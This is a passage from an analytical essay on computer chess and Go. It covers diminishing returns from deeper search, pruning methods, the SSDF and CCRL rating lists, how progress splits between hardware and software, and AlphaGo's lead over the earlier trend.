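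| Phoenix | 1996 | 228 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | about 200 | 80 |

All of these programs searched up to 9 plies, and the deeper version generally scored between 70% and 80% at every step. The Turk's scores even rose from 6 plies onwards. Lotech's larger gain fits the idea that search makes up for missing knowledge, although 16-game matches are too short to establish a difference of 37 points.

In checkers and Othello, extra plies brought smaller and smaller benefits. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, argued that the same was true of chess, but that the effect was hidden because programs searching up to 9 plies made so many errors and because self-play games were unusually long.

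A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the extra ply has a 5% chance of revealing something decisive on each move. Over 60 moves, the chance that this happens at least once is 95%. If the chance per move halves to 2.5%, the chance per game is still 78%. The benefit per move can therefore shrink a great deal before the match score changes much, especially when both sides give each other many opportunities.

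Heinz accepted neither the older results nor this explanation of them, because these matches, like Belle's, were too short to be statistically conclusive. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match.

### Fritz 6 against itself

Heinz then ran that experiment, starting in December 1999. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs, whose makers had added a handicap self-play option at his request. The program played two games from each opening position, with colours reversed. It kept its usual pruning and extensions, so the depths are nominal. As a check, Heinz had two identical 8-ply versions play 2,500 games, in which White scored 51.4%.

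The results below are for the deeper version in each match. The last column gives the share of non-drawn games that the deeper version won, calculated from Heinz's counts.

| Plies | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Share of decisive games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 | 81% |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 | 85% |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 | 81% |
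| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 | 80% |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 | 80% |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 | 79% |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 | 75% |

The gain per ply fell by half, from 169 points to 84. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the steps ending at 9 to 12 plies were worth less than those ending at 6 to 8. The data were still compatible with a single drop, from one constant gain up to 8 plies to a smaller constant gain after that, although Heinz thought this highly unlikely because the scores fell so steadily. Haworth (2003) recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had stated.

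These figures also allow a check of Newborn's formula, though only a rough one because they come from different programs. In Guid and Bratko's roughly level positions, Crafty's rate of new best moves fell from 32.3% at the sixth ply to 23.2% at the twelfth. From that decline, the formula predicts that Fritz's gain would fall from 159 points at the sixth ply to about 114 at the twelfth. Heinz measured a larger fall, to 84.

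### How many games it takes

In *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, one contributor predicted that the gain from doubling thinking time would fall from about 70 Elo points to 50 by 2017. The contributor also wished someone would play 1,000 games at each depth to reduce the noise. Would 1,000 games be enough to distinguish a gain of 70 points from a gain of 50?

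A 50-point advantage means an expected score of 57.1%, and a 70-point advantage means 59.9%. The experimenter is therefore looking for a difference of 2.8 percentage points between two matches. Heinz's formula for the standard error of a score w over n games is

s = √(w(1 − w)/n),

which is close to 0.49/√n for both matches. The standard error of the difference between them is about 0.70/√n. For a difference of 0.028 to reach the usual 95% threshold, 1.96 standard errors, n has to be about 2,400 games in each match. Even then, chance would hide a real difference of this size half the time. To detect it four times out of five takes about 4,900 games per match.

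Draws somewhat reduce the number of games needed. Heinz's formula treats every game as a win or a loss, but a drawn game adds less scatter than a decisive one. If a fraction D of the games are draws, w(1 − w) falls by D/4. When half the games are draws, the two requirements drop to about 1,200 and 2,400 games. A thousand games would still be slightly too few, and the older experiments, with 16 to 80 games per match, had far too few. With 80 games and a score of 76%, which corresponds to The Turk's 200 points per ply, the 95% interval runs from roughly 120 to 310 points.

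The forecast was about right or badly wrong, depending on the speed of the games. rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a collection of engine tests, includes matches in which Stockfish 9, a leading engine of 2018, played a copy of itself that had twice as much time. The doubling was worth 109 points when the side with more time had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but only 45 to 52 when it had five minutes or more. The matches at those longer times had just 100 or 200 games, too few to show whether the decline had levelled off.

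### What draws do to the score

In Heinz's table, the deeper version of Fritz lost about as often at 12 plies as at 7. It won less often because more games were draws. Among games that had a winner, it won close to 80% until the last match.

Draws pull any score towards 50%, which shrinks the Elo gap. If the 12-ply version had won 81% of its decisive games, as the 6-ply version did, the increase in draws would still have cut the gain from 159 points to about 105. By this calculation, draws account for roughly 54 of the 75 points by which Fritz's gain fell between the first match and the last.

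The decline is still real, since a draw is worth half a point however it comes about, but the draws make its cause harder to identify. The shallower side searched 5 plies in the first match and 11 in the last. An extra ply may reveal fewer winning ideas at greater depth, or the shallower side may have become good enough to draw more often after falling behind. Deep Blue's games against Kasparov have much the same ambiguity, and self-play alone doesn't resolve it. The problem is more serious among the best current engines, which draw most of their games against each other.

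### From self-play to other opponents

Self-play probably also overstates what an extra ply is worth against other opponents. Two copies of an engine share the same evaluation function and the same blind spots, so their games are decided almost entirely by what the deeper copy finds and the shallower one misses. Against a different engine, differences in evaluation decide many games, and an extra ply doesn't help with those. The size of the overstatement remained unclear. Heinz considered self-play the best method available but still described the size of its rating gaps as an unresolved question.

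The finding that the deeper search wins is much more dependable than any estimate of its margin. The deeper version of Fritz won all seven of Heinz's matches. In rebel13.nl's tests, Stockfish 9 and the older engine ProDeo each played a long series of matches against copies searching one ply deeper. The deeper copy won every match except Stockfish's last, at 30 plies against 31, which was tied after 100 games.

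The value of an extra ply in chess depends on the engine as well as the depth. For ProDeo, the second ply was worth 429 points, the ninth 142 and the fifteenth 76. Stockfish gained only 20 points from its third ply, but its gain rose to 254 at the ninth before falling to around 30 beyond the twentieth.

Matches between the two engines show that the same depth can mean very different things in different engines. With both limited to 4 plies, ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8. At 10 plies it scored 44%, and at 12 plies 30%. In rating terms, Stockfish gained about 580 points on ProDeo between 4 and 12 plies. Adding up the self-play gains of ProDeo and Stockfish 9 over the same range would have predicted only about 200. The versions of Stockfish differ, but the gap is large, and in this case self-play understated the change. rebel13.nl attributes Stockfish's poor results at low depths to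 extreme selectivity, meaning that it skipped so many moves that 4 of its plies covered far less than 4 of ProDeo's.

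## Hardware, pruning and rating lists, 1984 to 2017

Stockfish did badly at 4 plies and well at 12 because it left most of the search tree unsearched. By 2017 the other leading engines also left most of the tree unsearched, largely because of null-move pruning, which spread in the early 1990s, and late-move reductions, which spread from 2005.

### Null-move pruning

Null-move pruning assumes that the best move is better than no move at all, which is nearly always true in chess. When an engine reaches a position with d plies left to search, it proceeds as follows.

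1. It passes, which gives the opponent two moves in a row. It skips this test if its king is in check or if the opponent has just passed.
2. It searches the resulting position to d − 1 − R plies, where R is an extra reduction, usually 2 or 3.
3. If the score still reaches beta, the opponent has a better option earlier in the tree and would not allow this position. A real move should do at least as well as passing, so the engine abandons the position without trying one.
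4. If the score falls short of beta, the engine searches the real moves as usual.

With 8 plies left and R = 2, null-move pruning can replace an 8-ply search with a 5-ply one. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008) measured the saving on 138 tactical problems.

| Reduction | Positions searched, 9 plies | Positions searched, 10 plies | Growth | Problems solved at 10 plies |
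|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 1.65 billion | 11.04 billion | × 6.7 | 71 |
| R = 2 | 0.60 billion | 1.89 billion | × 3.1 | 66 |
| R = 3 | 0.27 billion | 0.86 billion | × 3.2 | 65 |

Growth over a single ply is only a rough guide to the effective branching factor, because alpha–beta trees grow unevenly between odd and even depths. On a second set of 869 positions, trees grew by an average factor of 4.4 per ply from 9 to 11 plies at R = 2, and 3.1 at R = 3.

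The method fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the position worse and passing would be best. Zugzwang is common when only kings and pawns remain, so engines switch the method off there. The shortened search can also miss a threat just beyond its last ply, which is another case of the horizon effect. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested 434 problems with a forced mate in four moves, or seven plies. Because of the pruning, an 8-ply search no longer examined everything within 8 plies, and it found 433 of the mates at R = 1 but only 385 at R = 2.

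Such pruning was still worthwhile. Programs that used it won every world computer championship from 1992 until the time of the study. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu also tried a safer version, in which the engine responds to a successful null-move test by searching one ply less deeply instead of abandoning the position at once. With R = 3, this version scored 68½ out of 100 against ordinary pruning with R = 2.

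### Late-move reductions

Late-move reductions exploit the order in which an engine tries its moves. Strong programs usually try the best move first, so the twentieth move they try is rarely good.

The engine searches the first three or four moves to full depth. If none produces a cut-off, it searches the remaining moves less deeply. If a shortened search returns a surprisingly good score, the engine repeats it at full depth. A programmer posting as Don in the forum discussion *LMR revisited* reduced the depth by one ply from the fourth move onwards and by two plies from about the twelfth.

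These reductions add up along a line. If a line contains three late moves and the engine takes off two plies for each, it stops searching that line six plies early. Chess Programming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions* traces the method's popularity to two open-source engines of 2005, Fruit and Glaurung, and notes that the method can often bring the effective branching factor below 2.

### The same work, three depths

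If an engine can examine a billion positions per move, and the work grows by a factor of b with each ply, it reaches a nominal depth of about log(1,000,000,000) / log(b) plies.

| Effective branching factor | Roughly typical of | Nominal depth | Gain from doubling the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | alpha–beta at its best, no pruning | 11.6 plies | 0.4 plies |
| 3 | null-move pruning | 18.9 plies | 0.6 plies |
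| 2 | late-move reductions as well | 29.9 plies | 1 ply |

The engine in the bottom row reports 18 more plies than the one in the top row but examined no more positions. At the old rate of 200 points per ply, those 18 plies would be worth about 3,600 rating points. That is twice the rise in the top rating between 1984 and 2017, and that rise also includes the effect of much faster computers.

A famous chess problem shows how far nominal depth can be from full depth. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Stockfish 14 a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, in which White has a forced mate 30 plies deep. A full search to 30 plies would find the mate, but Stockfish found it only at a nominal depth of 37, after 24 minutes. The solution includes a sacrifice that leaves White far behind in material. Stockfish probably placed that move late in its move list, so it searched the move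 less deeply.

Each engine has its own rules for what to skip, so their depths are not comparable. Rybka 3 reported three or four plies fewer than other engines would have for a similar search, yet it led the rating lists. Komodo and Stockfish were the two strongest engines of 2013 and 2014. Stockfish was known for extremely deep search, while Komodo searched more widely and relied more on positional judgement. They met in three finals of TCEC, an online engine championship. *The New Chess World Champion* records that Komodo won the first, Stockfish the second, and Komodo the third by 33½ to 30½. Komodo also topped the Swedish rating list at the end of both 2013 and 2014.

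Chess Daily News reported a common view after the first final that wide search with good positional understanding was slightly better than deep tactical search. The second final cast doubt on that view. The matches were too close to show which engine was stronger, but Stockfish's extra depth didn't give it a dependable lead.

### How the rating lists work

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) grew out of a group that Johan Enroth founded in 1979 along with a magazine (Chess Programming Wiki, *SSDF*). It rated programs from 1984 to 2023. Its testers played the programs against each other at a slow tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours and then 20 moves per hour (*The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*). Each entry on the list is a program on a particular computer, so one program can appear several times. By May 2023, the pool had grown to 435 entries and 162,991 games (*The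 SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*).

CCRL is a group of volunteers who have tested engines on their own machines since 2005. They adjust the time limits to make up for differences in the machines' speed. In the early years, each tester timed a standard task that took the reference computer 48 seconds. If the tester's computer took 55 seconds, the engines got 46 minutes for 40 moves instead of 40 minutes. CCRL gives its current standard as 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770K.

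To keep outside help out of the ratings, CCRL also bars engines from thinking during the opponent's turn, learning from earlier games or using their own opening books. Games start from general opening books of at most 12 moves. Two engines normally play 30 games against each other, and testers avoid pairing engines rated more than about 400 points apart. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) reports that 25 testers had run 1,394,344 games among 3,092 programs by May 2022.

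A 30-game match between equal engines has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 130 rating points if there are no draws. The rating lists have much smaller margins because they combine many matches. The average entry had played about 750 games on the Swedish list and 900 on CCRL's, which reduces the margin to around 25 points, or less with draws. Both lists publish such error bars, but these cover only chance in the game results, not whether the whole list is too high or too low.

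### The recalibration of 2000

Games between engines determine only the rating gaps between them, so SSDF used tournament games against Swedish players to set the overall level. The Chess Programming Wiki lists four reductions in that level between 1986 and 1989, totaling about 110 points. After 1991 the level stayed the same for nine years. It was based on 337 games from 1987 to 1991, although by 2000 the top programs were hundreds of points stronger than those that had played in these games.

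Robert Hyatt doubted that such an anchor could work. In a forum exchange of December 1999, he argued that the Swedish ratings had nothing to do with human ones, since monkeys who played only each other could also have ratings above 2800. Laight (1999) replied in *Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?* by quoting SSDF's claim that its computers would earn similar ratings against Swedish players.

In August 2000 SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, lowered every rating by 100 points because the best programs were doing worse against people than the list implied. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) quotes Karlsson's explanation and examines the evidence for the change. That evidence came from about 100 games played between 1997 and 2000 against people whose average international rating was below 2400, and only two of the events involved really strong players.

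### The top rating, 1984 to 2017

The table gives the highest rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year. There is no figure for 1994.

| Year | Rating | Year | Rating | Year | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1631 | 1996 | 2337 | 2007 | 2935 |
| 1985 | 1827 | 1997 | 2418 | 2008 | 3238 |
| 1986 | 1827 | 1998 | 2460 | 2009 | 3232 |
| 1987 | 1923 | 1999 | 2594 | 2010 | 3227 |
| 1988 | 1993 | 2000 | 2607 | 2011 | 3216 |
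| 1989 | 2027 | 2001 | 2709 | 2012 | 3221 |
| 1990 | 2138 | 2002 | 2759 | 2013 | 3241 |
| 1991 | 2127 | 2003 | 2791 | 2014 | 3295 |
| 1992 | 2174 | 2004 | 2800 | 2015 | 3334 |
| 1993 | 2235 | 2005 | 2808 | 2016 | 3366 |
| 1995 | 2306 | 2006 | 2902 | 2017 | 3406 |

The rise is 1,775 points in 33 years, or 54 a year, and a straight line fitted to all the data has almost the same slope. The series is partly a reconstruction, though. It has Chess Tiger at 2594 in 1999, while the list published that December had it at 2696, so someone seems to have applied the 2000 correction to earlier ratings. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), a widely available version of the series, is even less direct, because its compilers read the values for 1985 to 2019 off a Chess.com video.

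On this series, engines passed the best human in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 overtook Kasparov's peak of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) puts the crossing in 2005, with Shredder 9, but Shredder's rating of 2808 was still below that peak. An error in the list's overall level would shift the date more. If the list was 100 points too low, the crossing came in 2002, and if it was 100 points too high, in 2008. It seems more likely that the list was too high, since Sonas argued in late 2003 that it had continued to drift upwards after the correction, and found the top grandmasters and computers still very evenly matched.

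### What the straight line hides

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tested the Swedish series for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018 and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump was equal to four years of progress and came in 2008, when the top rating rose by 303 points.

Grace (2013) pointed out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Rybka 3 took the lead that year, and that SSDF also moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points at the time. In a discussion of his 2021 post, Hippke called the jump an artefact of that list. This is only partly right, because ratings on CCRL and a third list, CEGT, also jumped at about that time without a change in hardware.

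SSDF's move to a newer quad-core machine added several years of hardware progress to its ratings at once. Every year-end leader from 2001 to 2007 ran on a 1,200 MHz Athlon, so the gain of 226 points over those six years, or 38 a year, came from software. From 2008 to 2016 the leaders all ran on the quad-core machine and gained 128 points, or 16 a year.

If we subtract 120 points for hardware from Rybka 3's jump, 183 remain, which is 145 more than a normal year's software progress of 38 points. That is again a discontinuity of roughly four years, because removing the hardware lowers the earlier rate as well as the jump.

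Between 2008 and 2011, the top rating fell from 3238 to 3216, although the best available program can't get worse while the older ones still exist. At the start of 2012, the top engines on CEGT's list all dropped by around 200 points at once, which Grace attributes to a change of method. The rating process alone can therefore move ratings by 20 points, and occasionally by much more.

### Ratings against engines and against people

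Engines may also gain more rating points against each other than against people. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that programs share their main strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a slightly better one beats the others by an exaggerated margin. On that view, lowering every rating by 100 points was the wrong correction, because the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low.

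According to Sonas, the top computers performed at 2444 against people in 1995 to 1997, at 2647 in 1998 to 2000 and at 2709 in 2001 to 2003. That is a gain of 265 points from 1996 to 2002, the middle years of the first and last periods, while the top rating on the Swedish list rose by 422. Sonas also found that the recent gains had come only against weaker opponents, and that people rated 2550 or above did as well against computers as they had five years earlier. The comparison is rough because the programs, computers and opponents all varied. If it is approximately right, over a third of the rise on the Swedish list did not appear in games against people.

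Many long-run charts join such pools. A chart that switches from human to engine opponents may therefore look smooth even if the rate of progress changed at the switch.

### Dividing progress between hardware and software

Sonas estimated that around 2003, new hardware added about 40 points a year to ratings on the Swedish list and new software added about 30. Grace found that on equal hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006.

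Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gave hardware much more of the credit. They collected ratings and computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. They attributed the remaining 12% to other factors, such as better algorithms.

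That 12% is hard to accept as software's contribution. Computers and software improved over the same decades, so a correlation between ratings and computing power can include gains that came from software. The Swedish list avoids this problem for 2001 to 2007, when the hardware did not change and the top rating rose by 38 points a year. Thompson and colleagues' average for hardware and software together is 37.6 points a year. Their data also switch from games against people to games between computers in 2006.

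Controlled experiments better separate the effects of hardware and software. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, at the speeds of older machines. It matched Kasparov's level at about the speed of a 100 MHz 486 processor from 1994, whereas Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer to do so in 1997. Hippke concluded that better software was worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

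A year later Hippke published a reproducible version, based on the number of positions Stockfish searched on each processor instead of on general speed ratings. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006, so the gap was about ten years. The new date is also uncertain. One of the processors in the post, a Pentium 75 from 1995, would search about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move. With that many positions, Stockfish would be rated near 2980, going by Hippke's results. Hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years.

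The results also show why estimates of hardware's share differ so much. The value of a doubling in speed depends heavily on the starting speed, just as the gain per ply within one engine depends on the starting depth. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure research progress, applies a formula from Stockfish's developers, which implies 99 points per doubling, to Stockfish's whole history.

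| Estimate | Basis | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | programs from 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Grace | rule of thumb from forums | 60 |
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Stockfish's speed-up formula | 99 |
| Hippke | Stockfish 8, from 68,000 to 137,000 positions per move | 175 |
| Hippke | Stockfish 8, from 8.7 to 17.5 million positions per move | 14 |

The last figure comes from a match of only 100 games, so the true value could easily be 40. Another engine, Houdini 3, still gained 79 points when it went from 2 to 4 million positions per move, so the decline also depends on the engine. At 99 points per doubling, a software gain of 700 points is equivalent to about 130 times the computing power, but at 60 points per doubling it is equivalent to more than 3,000 times.

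### Old engines on new computers

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes for an experiment that would also run old engines on new machines. Christiano was concerned that modern engines are designed for modern computers, so some of their advantage may come from making better use of a large machine and would disappear on a small one.

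In the comments, Hippke first gave 70% of the credit to computing power and 30% to algorithms, then reversed the two figures when Christiano questioned them. The corrected split was still unreliable. It assumed a 400-fold increase in computing power over eight years and 70 points per doubling, which would give about 600 points, not the 375 Hippke used. Another commenter objected that the software figure was too high because it came from matches between versions of Stockfish.

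In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) played Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was much weaker but not by how much. Hippke therefore compared two engines closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well, while affordable processors became about eight times as fast over the same period.

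The eightfold speed-up gave Stockfish 3 another 189 points. That is 30% of the 631-point gap between the versions in Stockfish's own tests, but 50% of their 379-point gap on CCRL's list, where they played many other engines. Hippke therefore attributed 30% to 50% of the gain to hardware. Counting in doublings avoids choosing between the two gaps. Software accounted for five doublings and hardware for three, so hardware's share was 38%. All the games were very fast, and Stockfish 13 already used a small neural network, so the split may have been different for the engines of 2017.

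Over a longer period, whether hardware or software contributed more depends on the level of play. Hippke also compared Fritz, the 1995 world computer chess champion, with Stockfish 8. With the newer software, a team could have won the 1995 title using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Newer hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computation by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware had contributed much more at the 1995 level. Software mattered more at the 2015 level, because extra computing power could hardly bring Fritz up to that standard.

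## Go programs from tree search to neural networks, 2006 to 2023

Faster computers made chess programs stronger for decades. Go programs, however, gained little from extra processor power from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which draws on public games between people and leading programs.

### Why deeper search brought so little

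In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of legal moves per position as about 250, compared with 35 in chess.

At its best, alpha–beta has an effective branching factor of about 16 in Go and 6 in chess, so a program that examined a billion positions could search about 7.5 plies in Go and 11.6 in chess. A 7.5-ply search could still be useful, since the chess program Belle gained more than 200 rating points per ply at similar depths.

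Evaluation was the bigger obstacle. In chess, counting material gives a usable score. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which the players may not settle until dozens of moves later. Nobody had written a good evaluation function by hand, and searching an extra ply helps little if the scores at the end are unreliable.

Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. One amateur grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player gets at the start. In 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, played three young trainee professionals with an 11-stone handicap and won two of the games, which puts it at around 6 kyu. Programs in a yearly prize challenge of the time improved by a little less than one stone per year, according to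 Grace, but unevenly. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, let programs choose moves without an evaluation function. A program using it repeats four steps thousands of times per move.

1. **Select.** It starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree, preferring those with good results so far and those it has rarely tried.
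2. **Expand.** When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. **Simulate.** It plays fast, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, so the program never has to judge an unfinished position.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the average of every move on the path.

The best-known selection rule, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

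w/n + c√(ln N / n),

where the program has tried the move n times and won w of those simulations, N is the number of simulations through the current position, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A move that has won 30 of 50 simulations scores 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. A move that has won only 2 of 5 scores 0.40 + 0.48 = 0.88, so the program tries that one next. If it keeps losing, its bonus shrinks and the program goes back to the first move.

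The search tree grows deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. Each simulation runs to the end of the game but follows a single line, so the search has no real equivalent of a chess engine's nominal depth, and programmers count simulations instead.

Faster computers now improved play again. Grace's survey found gains of around 100 Elo points per doubling of computing power, with diminishing returns. Between 2009 and 2013 the program Zen rose by close to one dan a year on KGS, an online Go server. By 2015 Zen and its rival Crazy Stone had both reached 6 dan there. GnuGo, which used the older search methods, never got above 5 kyu, ten grades lower.

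### How AlphaGo used neural networks

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, kept tree search in its program AlphaGo but added two neural networks. The policy network proposes moves directly from the position, and the value network estimates who will win.

The team first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs. It predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The team then had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. Training it on every position from a smaller set of human games had failed because the network memorised the results.

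The networks changed three of the four steps. In selection, the bonus for a move became proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is now the number of visits to that move. A move with a probability of 40% and nine visits gets the same bonus as a move with a probability of 4% and no visits. In expansion, the policy network supplies these probabilities for the new position. In simulation, AlphaGo averages the result of a fast playout with the value network's estimate.

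Silver and colleagues also tested the program with one part removed at a time. The full program was rated 2890 on one machine. It lost 474 points without the value network, 713 without the playouts and 813 without the main policy network.

A stronger policy network could make a Go program weaker if it was slower. One version of AlphaGo's policy network beat the standard one in 69% of games when neither used search. Within AlphaGo's search, it won 5% of games, because it took 55 milliseconds to evaluate each position, compared with 5 milliseconds for the standard network.

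### Results and ratings

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. No program had previously beaten a professional without a handicap. The single-machine version also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The program trained entirely on games against itself. Its single network learned to predict both the winner and the moves that its own tree search would choose, and it used no random playouts. It won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

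The ratings below come from DeepMind's two papers, whose scales agree closely. The ranks are the best that each program had achieved on KGS.

| Player | Search | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo (5 kyu) | older methods | 431 |
| Pachi (2 dan) | tree search | 1298 |
| AlphaGo's policy network, 2015 | none | 1517 |
| Crazy Stone (6 dan) | tree search | 1929 |
| AlphaGo on one machine, 2015 | tree search | 2890 |
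| Fan Hui | human | 2908 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, 2017 | none | 3055 |
| AlphaGo on many machines, 2015 | tree search | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version, 2016 | tree search | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | tree search | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | tree search | 5185 |

Without looking any moves ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated higher than Fan Hui and within 100 points of the AlphaGo version that had beaten him. A ranking of these programs by search depth would have put it last. Search still helped, adding 2,130 points to the same network's rating.

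The large gaps in this table come mostly from games between programs, many of them DeepMind's own. As in chess, they may be larger than the gaps the same programs would show against people.

### How far above the trend?

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional, a figure based on expert opinion. Calculating a date from ratings instead requires a yearly trend, and at least two are reasonable. Zen's rise suggests one grade a year. The longer record, from Handtalk at 6 kyu in 1997 to Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan in 2015, gives 11 grades in 18 years, or about 0.6 a year.

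DeepMind equated one dan with about 230 Elo points. The table uses Crazy Stone's strength in 2015 as the trend value and converts AlphaGo's lead over that trend into years. The last row allows for five more months of normal progress.

| Version of AlphaGo | Lead over Crazy Stone | At 1 grade a year | At 0.6 grades a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest hardware tested | about 270 | 1.2 years | 1.9 years |
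| One machine | 961 | 4.2 years | 6.8 years |
| Many machines | 1,211 | 5.3 years | 8.6 years |
| Lee Sedol version | 1,810 | 7.5 years | 12.5 years |

The answer could therefore be from one year to more than twelve. Using only the last couple of years before AlphaGo, when progress had slowed, would give an even larger number. But programmers had begun adding neural networks in late 2014, and by January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan. Measuring from that program would shrink the gap by one grade.

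The conversion from Elo points to grades is also uncertain. Pachi and Crazy Stone were four dan apart on KGS but only 631 points apart in DeepMind's tournament, or 158 points per dan. Using that figure would raise every estimate by nearly half. Handicap games provide a check that doesn't depend on this conversion. AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone despite giving it four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under DeepMind's rules. That suggests a lead of about four grades, consistent with the 4.2 years in the table.

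Much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors, while the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, which run neural networks much faster. In DeepMind's scaling tests, changing only the hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well over 3000. Going from one machine to many used 22 times as many graphics chips and added 250 points, or about 56 points per doubling.

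A jump in spending can thus look like a jump in technique. The policy researcher Brundage (2018) found the same problem with Atari video games in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. Three of his forecasts of record scores had come true, but they would have failed if he had counted only systems that used the same amount of computing power as earlier ones. In an earlier essay on AlphaGo, he wrote that its win was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't obvious whether the win was ahead of a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware. That seems about right for the Fan Hui match. The version that played Lee Sedol is harder to explain this way, because it gained another 600 rating points in five months.

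On a longer timescale, progress in Go looks gradual. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level, before 1987, to superhuman level in 2017. The starting date is uncertain because early programs rarely played in tournaments against people.

### What forecasters could have known

Some forecasters did well. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength to predict superhuman play in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had just essentially solved a form of poker, expected it to take at most five years. Others, including Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected it to take another decade.

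The last three rows of this table are simple extrapolations from where programs stood in 2015. The rows based on ranks use computer-go.info's assumption that a 9-dan professional is equal to a 9-dan amateur, three grades above the best programs.

| Basis | Year for top human level | Compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Yamashita's trend line, 2011 | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Bowling, early 2015 | by 2020 | up to 4 years late |
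| Coulom, 2014 | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| Ranks, at 1 grade a year | 2018 | 2 years late |
| Ranks, at 0.6 grades a year | 2020 | 4 years late |
| More simulations from faster processors | about 2046 | 30 years late |

The last row assumes that Crazy Stone's rating had to rise from 1929 to about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level on DeepMind's scale. At 100 points per doubling, that takes about 16 doublings, or 31 years if processors double in speed every two years. With diminishing returns, it would take longer. A forecast based on ranks would therefore have been useful, as Levy's trend line was in chess, while one based on search would have been very inaccurate.

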